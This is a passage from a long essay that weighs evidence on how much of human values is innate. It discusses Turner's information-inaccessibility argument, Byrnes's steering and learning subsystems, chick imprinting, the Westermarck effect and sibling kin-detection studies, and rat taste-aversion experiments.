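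Cannell's evidence also leaves out the parts of the brain most important for motivation. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes assigns to the steering subsystem, help control hunger, sex and fear, and the rewiring experiments don't suggest that they learn from scratch. The experimenters trained the ferrets with rewards to test what they could see, and the animals wanted those rewards without any rewiring. Cannell himself considers the reward circuits innate.

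In Miller's terms, rewiring experiments test only the mechanistic blank slate. They don't support the functional blank slate, because a circuit that forms through learning may still have an evolutionary function.

### Arguing from the Stone Age

Woodward and Cowie think evolutionary psychologists reason in the wrong order when they infer mental mechanisms from ancestral problems. We can tell that a fossil bird hammered at trees for insects only because we have its reinforced beak and skull. Minds leave no such fossils, so in Woodward and Cowie's view, anyone who doesn't already know how the mind works can only guess at the problems our ancestors faced.

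They also deny that each problem has its own mechanism. Feathers evolved for warmth and later served for flight and display, and a single task such as judging depth uses several mechanisms with different histories. The philosopher David Buller, in *Adapting Minds* (2005), adds that ancestral problems are hard to describe in useful detail. "Find a mate" is too vague to predict a mechanism, and anything more precise depends on how our ancestors already thought and lived. Fodor doubted that selection had to build the mind piece by piece. He argued that because human and ape brains are physically so alike, small changes in the brain might have produced large changes in thought.

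Subrena Smith, another philosopher, made the most sweeping version of the argument. In a passage quoted in *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020), she argues that researchers can't show that the causes of behaviour today descend from the causes of similar behaviour in the past. A modern and an ancestral parent may both protect a child, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the same inherited mechanism produces the behaviour in both.

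Kurzban replies that biologists accept arguments from design in other species. When researchers found interlocking gears on the legs of a jumping insect, they inferred from images alone that the gears evolved to synchronise its jump. He asks why psychologists should have to meet a higher standard. Louise Barrett and her colleagues answer that gears are visible structures, whereas researchers infer a cheater-detection mechanism from behaviour. They suggest that behaviour may be a poor guide to mechanism because very different circuits can do the same thing. In one model, a small circuit in the lobster could produce the same rhythm in over 400,000 ways.

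Design can be good evidence of an evolved mechanism, and a theory becomes somewhat more credible when it predicts a surprising result, as Cosmides and Tooby's did with the reversed rule. But it is easy to invent a purpose for almost any habit. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, who defends the field, pleads "guilty as charged" to this in an extract published by Why Evolution Is True (*Steve Stewart-Williams on the value of evolutionary psychology*, 2020). He admits that his colleagues have sometimes proposed silly adaptations, and he asks for more care. That seems fair, and it means judging each proposed mechanism separately.

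### Specialised but learned

Reading is fast, automatic and hard to switch off, and damage to the particular patch of cortex it relies on can destroy the ability. By most of the usual signs, it is a module. Yet writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so natural selection can't have produced a mechanism for reading.

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist, generalises from this case in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She argues that people also acquire imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds largely through culture, and she has extended the approach to norms. In her account, children build these "gadgets" with general learning processes and pass them on as adults. Many researchers think she goes too far, especially about language, and reading itself depends on evolved abilities to see shapes and understand speech. Still, her argument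 shows that the presence of a specialised skill in adults isn't enough to establish that the skill is innate.

Heyes accepts that children are born with some traits, including a tolerant, sociable temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and an unusually powerful ability to learn. She thinks people inherit an interest in others that keeps them learning, and that they learn their ways of thinking from their culture.

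### The Müller-Lyer illusion

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point outwards on one line and inwards on the other. Most people see the second line as longer, even after measuring both. Fodor took this as a clear case of encapsulation, because what people know does not change what they see.

In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits compared how strongly people in different societies experience the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the angled fins at their ends. American students in Evanston, Illinois, judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in the Kalahari showed almost no illusion. The researchers suggested that people who grow up among rooms and square buildings learn to interpret such angles as corners in depth. Joseph Henrich,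 Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan featured the data prominently in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), which argues that psychologists generalise too readily from Western subjects. If upbringing can affect how long a line looks, claims about universal jealousy or fairness seem very shaky when they rest on studies of American students.

Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone challenged this in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?* (2025). They point out that fish and birds are also susceptible to the illusion, though they didn't learn it from living in houses. Curved figures with no straight lines or corners can produce it, and blind people can feel it in raised lines. Children born blind were susceptible soon after surgery gave them sight. Amir and Firestone also find that the older cross-cultural results are inconsistent and may have methodological problems.

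Their evidence makes it unlikely that growing up among right angles creates the illusion, although experience could still change its strength. Even if Segall's figures are correct, they don't rule out an innate mechanism that experience adjusts. Variation between cultures is therefore weak evidence against an innate contribution unless researchers also know how the trait develops. Similarly, a trait shared by all cultures may still be learned, just as every child learns that dropped cups fall. An illusion about line lengths also can't settle whether people learn their sense of fairness.

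### Thinking, seeing and wanting

This dispute is more about how people reason and perceive than about what they want. Even if cheat detection were proven to be an evolved module, we would learn little about human values from that alone. Someone can notice that a man broke a rule by eating cassava without a tattoo and not mind that he did. Similarly, a swindler may be very good at spotting chances to cheat without disapproving of cheating.

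Some of the criticism does apply to motivation. David Buss and colleagues reported in 1992 that 60 per cent of male American students, but only 17 per cent of female students, would find a partner's sexual infidelity more upsetting than emotional infidelity. Buss attributes the gap to different evolved mechanisms in men and women. Buller proposes that both sexes inherit the same jealousy, which responds to threats to a relationship, but learn different beliefs about which affairs are threatening. Jealousy is innate on both accounts, but they differ on how much of its detail is innate, and claim (b) depends on that.

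Critics who attribute people's desires to culture also need to explain how a fact about a culture becomes something that a person wants. Carruthers complains that they rarely do, beyond vaguely appealing to imitation. Shard theory offers a mechanism, but it works only if the innate rewards respond to the right events.

The objections to arguing from the Stone Age are also weakest for basic motives. Other mammals get hungry, feel fear and care for their young, so researchers can compare species instead of guessing what early humans felt. The objections therefore weaken the case for innate theories about exchange or other minds more than the case for innate wants. They leave open how specific those wants can be. A gene could plausibly help make sugar taste good, but it is much less clear how one could make a child dislike cheating before she knows what cheating is.

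## Whether genes can target a concept that must be learned

Love for one's family, fear of death and disapproval of cheating all involve concepts that a child has to learn. In 2022 Turner argued that genes can't directly attach values to such concepts, because they can't locate a concept that the brain will form only later. He called this obstacle *information inaccessibility*. If he is right, people have no innate circuit that rewards them for thinking about their relatives, which gives some support to claim (b), that the innate part of human values is simple. But most people care about their relatives, and it would be odd if natural selection had nothing to do with it. Much of the debate is about how genes could influence such values indirectly.

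### Turner's argument

Turner starts from a problem in AI. Suppose engineers want a machine to value trees. The trained network will probably contain some representation of trees, but before training nobody can tell which parts of the network will hold it, so nobody can write code in advance that finds it and rewards the machine for using it. He thinks genes are in the same position with a child's brain. His argument runs roughly as follows:

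1. People learn concepts such as "death" and "my family" during their lives, probably in the cortex, where the detailed connections start out more or less random.
2. Which neurons come to represent a concept therefore varies from person to person, and the genome doesn't fix it in advance.
3. An innate circuit that responded to a concept would have to connect to those neurons, and genes can wire a circuit only to a predictable place.
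4. So genes can't build a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death and stays silent otherwise.

This argument does not apply to signals from the senses. The cells that carry signals out of the eye are in the same place in everyone, so genes could connect those cells to a crude detector for cute faces that triggers a reward. Turner has no objection to that kind of circuit, but he does object to the idea that genes specify circuits that detect when a person is thinking about her family, suspects a swindle or believes that someone outranks her.

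Byrnes describes the difficulty in more physical terms. Most people may store their concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even in the same millimetre, but a cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons. Young children often have no such concept, and some cultures may have two. He doesn't think humans have an innate fear of death, but if they did, he would expect it to depend on learning in some way.

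The argument relies heavily on step 1. Experiments with compressed networks show that a small genome can produce a network with useful content from the start, so the cortex might not begin as randomly as Turner supposes. If its initial wiring reliably made one patch respond to people, step 2 would fail for the concept of a person, though it would still hold for that of an exam. Turner thinks concepts could be inaccessible to the genome even if the cortex doesn't learn from scratch, but he acknowledges the argument is cleanest if it does.

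He also presents the issue as a three-way choice, in which at least one of these must be true:

- Genes reach learned concepts by some method that engineers could also use on an AI.
- Genes reach them by a method that engineers can't copy.
- Genes can't directly reach most of the concepts that matter.

Turner argues for the last of these, but the options are compatible. One of his critics thinks genes target some concepts by methods engineers could copy, but fail to target many others.

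### People born blind

Turner considers one way step 2 might be wrong. Perhaps the cortex always forms concepts in the same relative positions. Edge detectors form in the first visual area and shape detectors further along, and the concept of a person might form at a reliable distance from both. Genes could then connect a circuit to the place where that concept is expected to form.

Turner responds with the case of people blind from birth. Their cortex develops a very different layout, so the circuit would connect to the wrong neurons, and they would lack whatever concern for others depended on it. But blind people care about others as much as anyone does. He concludes that either the circuit doesn't exist or it isn't an important reason why people care.

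This is a good argument against a circuit that relies on vision alone, but a weaker one against a circuit that also responds to voices and touch. The brain's layout may also differ less between people than Turner assumes. In 2020 Ratan Murty and colleagues scanned people who were blind from birth while they felt 3D-printed faces, and found a preference for faces in roughly the same region as in sighted people. This suggests that some broad categories have a predictable general location in the brain, though not one precise enough for genes to target a particular neuron.

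Turner first put the chance that evolution had produced such a workaround for the concept of other people at under 4 per cent. After a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, he gave 8 per cent to the idea that genes target several interesting mental events. He lowered this to 3 per cent in August 2022, partly because of the psychologist Daniel Lehrman's argument in the 1950s that behaviour shouldn't be called innate without studying how it develops. For example, chicks peck soon after hatching, but the pecking may develop from movements they made inside the egg.

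In October 2024 Turner raised his estimate from 3 to 30 per cent because of gradient routing, a way of training artificial networks so that what they learn from chosen data ends up in a chosen part of the network. If the brain does something similar, genes could influence where a concept forms instead of having to find it afterwards. Turner says it isn't clear that brains do this, but people who cite the 2022 argument as settled are more confident in it than he is.

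### Selection and mechanism

Miller thought the argument rested on a misunderstanding of evolution. Gene variants build slightly different bodies and brains, and the variants that work better spread. Natural selection never has to "scan" a finished brain and copy its design back into the genes. If genes couldn't produce an adaptation without such a scan, he wrote, they couldn't produce a spine or a retina either.

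Pope replied that he and Turner were making a claim about mechanism. Chemistry limits how a cell can work without preventing it from working. Similarly, an innate circuit can interact with learned concepts, but only in certain ways, and he wanted to know which ones evolution had used. Pope seems right, because selection can only choose among circuits that genes can build. The body plan fixes where a spine grows, but apparently not where a concept of family forms.

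For the same reason, evidence that a value is heritable doesn't refute Turner. He gives the example of mathematical skill, which is partly heritable although our ancestors had little use for algebra. Genes might affect it by changing how quickly certain brain regions learn, without any circuit that detects numbers. One commenter proposed a sharper test, finding a gene whose only visible effect is on how people think about power. That would show that genes can influence a single learned concept, even if indirectly, but nobody in the exchange could point to such a gene.

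Still, Miller's reply gives some reason to be less confident than Turner. Turner often argues that he can't think of a mechanism that would work. This is fairly weak evidence, because selection has had hundreds of millions of years to produce arrangements that nobody would think of.

### Older goals and crude detectors

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, says Turner overlooks how much evolution had achieved before the cortex existed. Simple animals without a cortex regulate their energy, avoid danger and look for mates. Kulveit thinks genes tied the newer parts of the brain to these older control systems through *interoception*, the sense of the body's internal state. The cortex learns to predict signals such as hunger and a racing heart, so its concepts become linked to those signals as they form. Imagining a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can set off the bodily response to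 a threat.

Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but he asked whether anyone knew that genes gain access to abstract concepts in this way. He also couldn't see how it helped to explain love for one's family. Kulveit's proposal does add hunger and alarm to the list of signals with fixed locations, because they arrive along known routes, as light does. But it doesn't explain what sets off the alarm the first few times, before the child has learned what a weapon is.

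Cannell proposes a solution to that part called "proxy matching". Genes supply a simple detector for a *proxy cue*, a signal that usually accompanies the thing that mattered for reproduction. The detector only has to be right often enough during an early period, while the brain learns a much better representation of the same thing, which gradually takes over. Cannell expects characteristic mistakes wherever evolution has used this method. For instance, people get angry at printers and doors, as they would if a crude cue for being thwarted triggered anger. He thinks jealousy misfires this way less often because it builds on an existing attraction to a particular person.

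Another commenter suggested that genes might specify a concept through a few examples. A circuit could respond to whichever neurons are most active in several situations that involve death, such as serious illness, loss of consciousness and the sight of a body that no longer moves. This could work even if one culture believed in ghosts and another didn't, as long as their concepts of death covered the same core cases. Pope was unconvinced because adults often have to explain to children that death is bad and that the dead person hasn't just gone away. He wouldn't expect this if genes attached the aversion to the concept once children had learned it. He also thinks people can work out that death is bad from the other things they want.

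Turner and Pope accept that crude sensory detectors can shape what people come to value. Turner told another commenter that imprinting, in which a young bird learns to follow its mother, isn't a case of genes reaching an inaccessible concept, because the bird can see what it imprints on. He's right, but this makes the disagreement smaller than it first appears. Both sides think genes influence learned values through simple signals, and they disagree about whether to call this "direct" and how many values it can explain. Turner's best challenge is to ask which cue the genes would use. He says he can't think of one that would reliably pick out "someone is cheating me", and none of his critics has given a detailed answer.

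### Imprinting in chicks

The clearest example of a proxy cue comes from newly hatched birds. Konrad Lorenz made imprinting famous in the 1930s with goslings that followed him as if he were their mother. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and Johan Bolhuis showed that imprinting involves at least two processes.

Researchers hatched chicks in the dark and showed each one either a rotating red box or a rotating stuffed hen. Two hours later, the chicks tended to approach whichever object they had seen. By the next day, both groups' preferences had shifted towards the hen. Even chicks that had seen neither object came to prefer the hen, provided they'd had a chance to move about, for example in a running wheel in the dark. The hen's exact appearance hardly mattered. A stuffed duck or polecat attracted chicks as well as the hen did, and so did a hen with its parts jumbled, as long as its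 head and neck were in order.

The researchers also damaged a small region of the chicks' forebrain. These birds had great difficulty learning to prefer the red box, but they still developed a preference for the hen. So chicks seem to have an innate attraction to anything with a head and neck, and a separate system that learns what one particular object looks like. In a farmyard, the attraction keeps a chick near its mother while the learning system learns what she looks like, but in a laboratory it can learn a red box instead.

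Byrnes sketches how such a system might work in goslings in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, part of a series on brain-like AI. He thinks a crude detector in the midbrain responds to anything roughly mother-like during a critical period, 13 to 16 hours after hatching. Each time it responds, it trains a second circuit to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. After the critical period, the training stops and the second circuit keeps what it has learned. Genes fix the connection that carries this circuit's output, so an innate reward for staying close to the mother can use that output. Byrnes presents this as an exercise and says he hasn't read the imprinting literature closely. The chick experiments fit the general idea, but a box with no head or neck can also train the learning system, so the attraction to heads can't be the only thing that trains it.

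### How an innate reaction could reach a learned concept

Byrnes applies the same idea to people in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), his current answer to the problem Turner raised. He calls this problem the "symbol grounding problem". The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds up a huge store of unlabelled concepts, and the steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate reactions. Some of the concepts have to become connected to the right reactions.

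His non-social example is a fear of spiders:

1. A detector in the brainstem responds to a skittering movement and makes the person jumpy. It is crude, so a centipede can set it off and a motionless spider may not.
2. The brainstem pulls her attention to whatever moved.
3. A learning circuit, which Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, adjusts itself to predict the jumpy reaction from the concepts that are active at that moment.
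4. Later, the predictor can cause the reaction by itself, for instance when a friend says there is a spider behind her.

A standard learning rule shows how this gets round the problem of the unpredictable address. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on be the activity of her learned concepts, *s* the strength of the innate reaction and *p* the predictor's output:

p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

After each event, every weight changes by

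Δwᵢ = η(s − p)xᵢ

where η is the learning rate. Suppose all the weights start at zero, η is 0.5, and the concept "spider" has activity 1 each time the detector produces a reaction of strength 1. After one encounter its weight is 0.5, after two it is 0.75, and after three it is 0.875. The thought of a spider alone now produces almost the full reaction. Genes have to specify where *s* comes from and where *p* goes, but not which *x* stands for spiders. The rule finds that out from experience.

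Attention matters because the rule strengthens every active concept. In Byrnes's example, someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. Without step 2, the daydreamer would learn to feel jumpy about Taylor Swift. Byrnes thinks the brainstem also controls when the predictor learns, which keeps the predictor from learning from imagined scenes.

It is harder to explain how genes could target other people's feelings, because no sense organ detects them directly. Byrnes thinks that innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking activate a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of another person". For a fraction of a second, this signal stops a person from attending to her own bodily state, so the feelings her cortex represents tend to be the ones she associates with the other person. A predictor that has learned to recognise her own distress responds to these feelings,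 and the steering subsystem can treat its response as evidence that the other person is in distress. This feels bad if she regards him as a friend and good if she regards him as an enemy.

The proposal explains how a few simple detectors could produce compassion without any circuit that contains the concept of compassion. If it is right, according to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, innate social reactions can respond directly to what another person seems to feel, but not to what that person sees or thinks. Researchers could in principle test this, and Byrnes thinks it matches everyday experience. He argues that the steering subsystem can't use the information that someone is looking at a saxophone, but can respond to bodily states it already handles, such as arousal or goosebumps.

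Byrnes calls the innate detectors and the predictors "rock-solid", feels fairly good about the role of attention and the reading of other people's feelings, and describes his specific circuits for compassion and spite as speculative. The animal evidence is suggestive at best. Rats will free a trapped companion they are friendly towards, but Byrnes points out that they might simply find a happy squeak rewarding.

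His account also suggests how genes might shape people's feelings about cheating. He thinks the same circuit makes people want approval, because the innate detectors respond most strongly when someone looks at or speaks to them, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about them. A child who wants approval and learns that people frown on cheating has a reason not to cheat. This doesn't yet explain why she resents a classmate whose cheating doesn't harm her, so the account is missing at least one step.

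### Growing up together

Recognising siblings is the best-studied case in humans. Genes that lead people to help close relatives can spread because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. Genes that lead people to avoid having children with close relatives can also spread, because such children are more often unhealthy. But nobody can see genetic relatedness, so any innate mechanism has to rely on a cue that tends to accompany it.

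The Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck suggested one in 1891. He proposed an innate aversion to sex between "persons living very closely together from early childhood". These would usually be brothers and sisters, but he didn't think an instinct could tell kin from non-kin, which anticipates part of Turner's argument by more than a century. Sigmund Freud held the opposite view, that children desire their relatives and learn to repress it, and for much of the twentieth century most social scientists rejected Westermarck's idea. (Whether written laws against incest grew out of the aversion is a separate question, about culture.)

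To test the idea, researchers looked for unrelated people who had grown up like siblings. Arthur Wolf found some in northern Taiwan, where families used to arrange two kinds of marriage. In a "major" marriage, the couple met on their wedding day. In a "minor" marriage, the groom's family adopted the bride as a young girl and raised her with him. Wolf compared over 14,000 marriages and found that major marriages produced 25 per cent more children than minor ones, which were two and a half times as likely to end in divorce. The younger the bride was when she was adopted, the fewer children the couple had, especially if she was under three. Justine McCabe found a similar pattern in a Lebanese village, where marriages between cousins who had often grown up in close contact produced 23 per cent fewer children than other marriages and were four times as likely to end in divorce.

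Critics have proposed other explanations for Wolf's results. Minor marriages had lower status, and the adopted girls may have suffered from losing their parents or from harsh treatment in their new home. Low status doesn't easily explain why the age of adoption mattered, since it applied to all minor marriages. Harsh treatment might, because a girl adopted younger would have endured more years of it.

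Shor and Simchai (2009), the best-known critics of this research, point out in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* that couples in Wolf's minor marriages still had more than four children on average. Growing up together may have reduced their desire for each other, but evidently didn't replace it with disgust.

### The kibbutz studies

Shor and Simchai focused mainly on the Israeli kibbutzim, collective farms where children used to live in groups of the same age, sleeping in a children's house and seeing their parents for a few hours each afternoon. In 1971 Joseph Shepher published data on 2,769 marriages among people from 211 kibbutzim. Only 14 couples, or 0.5 per cent, came from the same children's group, and none of these had been together for the whole of their first six years. Shepher calculated that about 4 per cent of the marriages, or around 110, should have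 been within a group. He concluded that the difference was due to an instinct that formed by the age of six.

However, marriage records are a poor measure of desire. Nearly all these young people left for military service before they married, and met many new partners there. Researchers also disagree about whether the kibbutzim discouraged romance within a group. Shepher said parents would have welcomed such marriages, but Shor and Simchai found that his only evidence was one parent's joke. Other observers described strict disapproval of sex between group members, and one reported that such sex became quite common in the 1970s, after attitudes had relaxed.

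Unlike Shepher, Shor and Simchai asked people how they had felt. They interviewed 60 adults from 22 kibbutzim who had all spent at least their first six years in a children's group. Attraction to members of the group was common, and only two of the 60 reported any sexual aversion. Shor and Simchai think that people in close-knit groups they can't leave hold back from romance because it could damage the group and cause lasting embarrassment. They repeated their challenge in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2012), in an exchange with other sociologists.

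Their interviews are strong evidence against a general disgust but weaker evidence against a reduction in desire. The average interviewee spent about eighteen years with six group members of the opposite sex, so a single remembered crush could be enough to count as attraction. There was also no comparison group of people who had attended ordinary schools. Finally, the interviewees knew that the other children weren't their siblings, and their real siblings lived in the same community, so a kibbutz group may have provided only part of the usual cue.

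In 2012 Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel surveyed people who had grown up in such groups and found that those who had lived together longer were more generous to each other and more averse to sex with each other. Together, the studies suggest that shared childhood lowers sexual interest by degrees, and that Westermarck's word "aversion" is too strong for many of those affected.

### Two cues for siblings

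Real families make a better test, because the mechanism, if there is one, evolved in them. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) surveyed over 600 people, most of them young adults. They predicted that people would use two cues to recognize siblings. An older child can see her mother caring for a newborn, which is very good evidence that the baby is her sibling. A younger child wasn't born yet when his older sister was a newborn, so he has to rely on how many years they live together.

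The surveys measured altruism toward siblings and sexual aversion to them, which otherwise have little in common. For altruism, participants reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to them. For sexual aversion, they rated or ranked how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, and ranked incest between siblings from another family against other wrongs such as robbery and speeding. The table gives each measure's correlation with the number of years the participant and sibling had lived together before the participant turned 18.

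| Measure | Sibling pairs | Participant did not see the newborn cue | Participant saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 287 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 74 | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked | 243 | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated (men only) | 246 | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Years of living together predicted every outcome, but only among people who hadn't seen the newborn cue. Those who had seen it scored fairly high however long they had lived with the sibling. The others needed about 14 to 18 years together to reach the same level. Lieberman and colleagues infer that the brain combines the cues into a single estimate of kinship, which then affects both generosity and sexual interest. If living together worked only by making siblings fonder of each other, it would be hard to explain why the number of years didn't matter for people who had seen the newborn cue.

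How long people had lived together mattered more than what they believed about their relatedness. Even among siblings who knew they were related only by adoption or a parent's remarriage, those who had lived together longer showed more altruism and more aversion. Lieberman and colleagues also argue that people can't learn the cues. To discover that years together are a sign of kinship, a child would first need some other way of telling who her kin were. Someone could tell her, but then her beliefs should have predicted her feelings better than they did.

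One reason for caution is that nobody observed mothers with their newborns. Participants counted as having seen the cue if they had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and were certain that they had the same mother. The correlations are also moderate. Squaring them shows that years together accounted for between 6 and 17 per cent of the variation among people who hadn't seen the newborn cue. Average disgust was very high in every group, at 11.7 for women and 11.1 for men on a scale from 0 to 12, so the cues explain small differences near the top of the scale. Teaching and custom could be responsible for much of the overall level, but so could the cues, since most siblings live together for many years.

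Later studies have mostly supported the two cues. Lieberman and other colleagues found the same pattern of altruism in samples from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina, and seeing one's father care for a newborn made no difference. In *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, Luo (2011) predicted and found that men who hadn't seen the newborn cue were more averse to incest if their sister was within about three years of their own age. That supports a sensitive period in early childhood, whereas Lieberman and colleagues had found that the total number of years living together was the better predictor.

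The results on sexual aversion are less consistent than those on altruism. In the 2007 study, moral opposition to incest depended on years spent with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not of the same sex. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, which studied a small sample of women, found that their disgust and moral judgements depended on years spent with a sister, but not with a brother. This doesn't fit the theory well, because a woman's sister poses no risk of inbreeding. *An experimental test of the Westermarck effect* found that women were more averse than men to faces that resembled a sibling, but resemblance to the participant's own face had no effect on either sex. These results are consistent with a mechanism that relies on familiarity with siblings rather than on comparison with oneself.

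### When the cue and kinship come apart

If genes pick out kin by proxy cues, people should have family feelings towards anyone who provides the cues, related or not. Research broadly supports this. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* (2020), a study of families with full, half- and stepsiblings, reports that living together affects sibling relations more than genetic relatedness does. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Sense of Family* notes that step- and adopted siblings tend to avoid sex with one another even when they know they aren't related.

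The opposite mismatch occurs when adoption separates brothers and sisters who later meet as adults. They are related but have had none of the cues, so they should feel no special aversion. *Incest, incest avoidance, and attachment*, which defends a version of Westermarck's hypothesis, names incest after adoption as a neglected source of evidence. Some reunited relatives have described strong attraction. It is hard to know how common this is, because those who feel nothing unusual have no reason to report it.

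These mismatches are what we would expect if Turner's argument is right. A circuit that could detect the concept "my biological sister" would exclude stepsisters and include sisters separated at birth. The evidence instead suggests that genes supply two cues, a rule for combining them, and a connection to two motives, while experience determines which people the feelings apply to. This mechanism is more specific than the word "crude" suggests, but it would take little code to write down.

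Proxy cues may not explain every social value. Siblings are an easy case because they are physically present for years and a mother with a newborn is easy to notice. For this reason, Turner himself said that family didn't seem very inaccessible. Being cheated has no such constant appearance, and a person may discover it only from a bank statement. Genes might still influence how people feel about being cheated, but only through a longer chain of learning, with more places for upbringing to change the result.

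The example is also relevant to claim (c), that the details of the innate part matter little. If people recognised kin by resemblance instead of years together, a boy might feel less for his stepsister and more for a half-sister he had just met. He would still love his family, but it would include different people. Changing how kinship affects sexual interest could be much more serious. If the estimate of kinship increased desire instead of reducing it, the same childhood would make him attracted to his sister.

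## Innate rewards and attention biases that steer learning

The research on siblings suggests that genes can shape a value without encoding the concept it applies to, as long as the brain reacts to the right cues. Byrnes extends this idea to the whole brain and proposes that a small, mostly innate part rewards, trains and directs a much larger part that learns. Experiments on rats, monkeys and infants show some of what the innate part might contribute.

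### The learning and steering subsystems

In *Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), a chapter of his series on brain-like AI, Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions that the genome specifies.

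Byrnes compares the steering subsystem's reactions to the part of a company's software that handles its particular rules, such as which forms to attach to a Texan tax return. A cold animal gets goosebumps. When an animal is underfed, its steering subsystem makes it hungry, rewards it for getting food, slows its growth and dulls its pain. Some reactions don't involve the learning subsystem at all. For example, a mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird of prey. A mouse that had to learn this by trial and error might not survive. The steering subsystem needs its own crude senses for this, so signals from the eyes go to the superior colliculus in the brainstem as well as to the visual cortex.

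Signals pass between the two subsystems in both directions:

- The steering subsystem sends rewards, which change what the animal wants, and signals that draw its attention to certain things. In humans these probably include faces and speech.
- It also reports its own reactions, such as fear or salivation, which train short-term predictors like the one in the spider example.
- These predictors, which Byrnes also calls thought assessors, send their predictions back. One predicts how good the current thought or plan is overall, and perhaps hundreds of others predict particular reactions.

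The steering subsystem gets information about the future only from the predictions. They let it respond to an expected meal even though it has no concept of a restaurant.

### From one reward to many values

A very short reward function can produce a very large value function, because the learner can attach a value to every situation it can tell apart. A standard learning rule shows how this happens. When the learner moves from one situation, *s*, to the next, *s*′, it updates its estimate of how good *s* is:

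V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here *r* is the reward, α is the learning rate, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a child has only one innate reward, which is 1 for a sweet taste and 0 for everything else. At her grandmother's house she goes into the kitchen, sees the biscuit tin and gets a biscuit. If α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and all values start at zero, she learns the following:

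| Visits | Value of seeing the tin | Value of entering the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| Many | 1 | 0.9 |

She comes to like the kitchen, although her reward function covers only taste. With more visits she could come to like the road to the house and her grandmother's voice in the same way. Twenty yes-or-no features can distinguish over a million situations, and a learner can assign values to them all without a longer reward function. Real learners generalise across situations instead of storing each value separately, but they still get most of the content from experience. The example therefore shows how claim (a), that most of the information in values comes from experience, could be true. It doesn't support claim (b), that the innate part is simple, because it assumes a simple reward function.

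### Counting kinds of cell

Some evidence about the innate part comes from recent maps of the mouse brain, which classify neurons by the genes they use. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) compares the number of neurons in each region with the number of cell types. In the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, regions with far more neurons have only slightly more types. In the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum, the number of types rises faster than the number of neurons. Chen and Macosko conclude that evolution expands the learning subsystem mainly by making more copies of the same units, and expands the steering subsystem mainly by adding new kinds of cell, each with a particular job.

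Their paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and it isn't independent support for Byrnes, whom they thank for inspiring the division and for help during the writing. It also makes (b) seem less likely, because they describe the reward function as a long list of separate drives. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itching, nausea or the effects of social isolation. But we can't infer the length of the reward function from the number of cell types, because many of these cells control breathing or swallowing, and swallowing alone involves dozens of muscles in the head.

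Byrnes separates the two subsystems by whether they learn from scratch, not by their age. His division resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which a mammalian brain evolved on top of a reptilian one, but he says both of his subsystems are ancient. The earliest vertebrates had them, and fruit flies have something similar.

The claim that one part learns and the other is fixed is harder to defend, because puberty, body fat and social rank can all change the strength of innate drives. *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline* (Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues, 2014) reports that a single day of drinking strong salt water reduced rats' appetite for salt. Chen and Macosko compare such changes to updating a variable in a program, which is much simpler than training a network.

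It is also unclear whether the learning subsystem starts from scratch. A region with few cell types could still have useful innate wiring, as the experiments with compressed networks suggest. If it does, rewards would still be distinct from what an animal learns from them, but more of the innate contribution would be in the prior.

### Taste, illness and shock

Rats learn some associations more easily than others. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. They made some rats ill with X-rays or a drug and gave others electric shocks. They then tested the rats with sweet water without the light and noise, and with plain water accompanied by both.

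Rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water but not the "bright, noisy" water, and rats that had been shocked did the reverse. If taste were simply easier to notice, the shocked rats would have avoided the sweet water too. If illness were simply a worse punishment, the ill rats would have avoided both. Only a bias towards particular pairings explains both results. Garcia's group later repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size and taste, and again the rats linked illness to taste and shock to size.

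*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a retrospective by a longtime researcher on the problem, says the original experiment lacked important controls, which later studies added. In 1982 Gemberling and Domjan, using texture instead of light and noise, found a similar bias in one-day-old rats, which had had almost no chance to learn that bad food makes them ill. The bias also differs between species. Wilcoxon and colleagues reported in 1971 that quail, which find their food by sight, could associate illness with the colour of water, and that colour affected them more than taste did.

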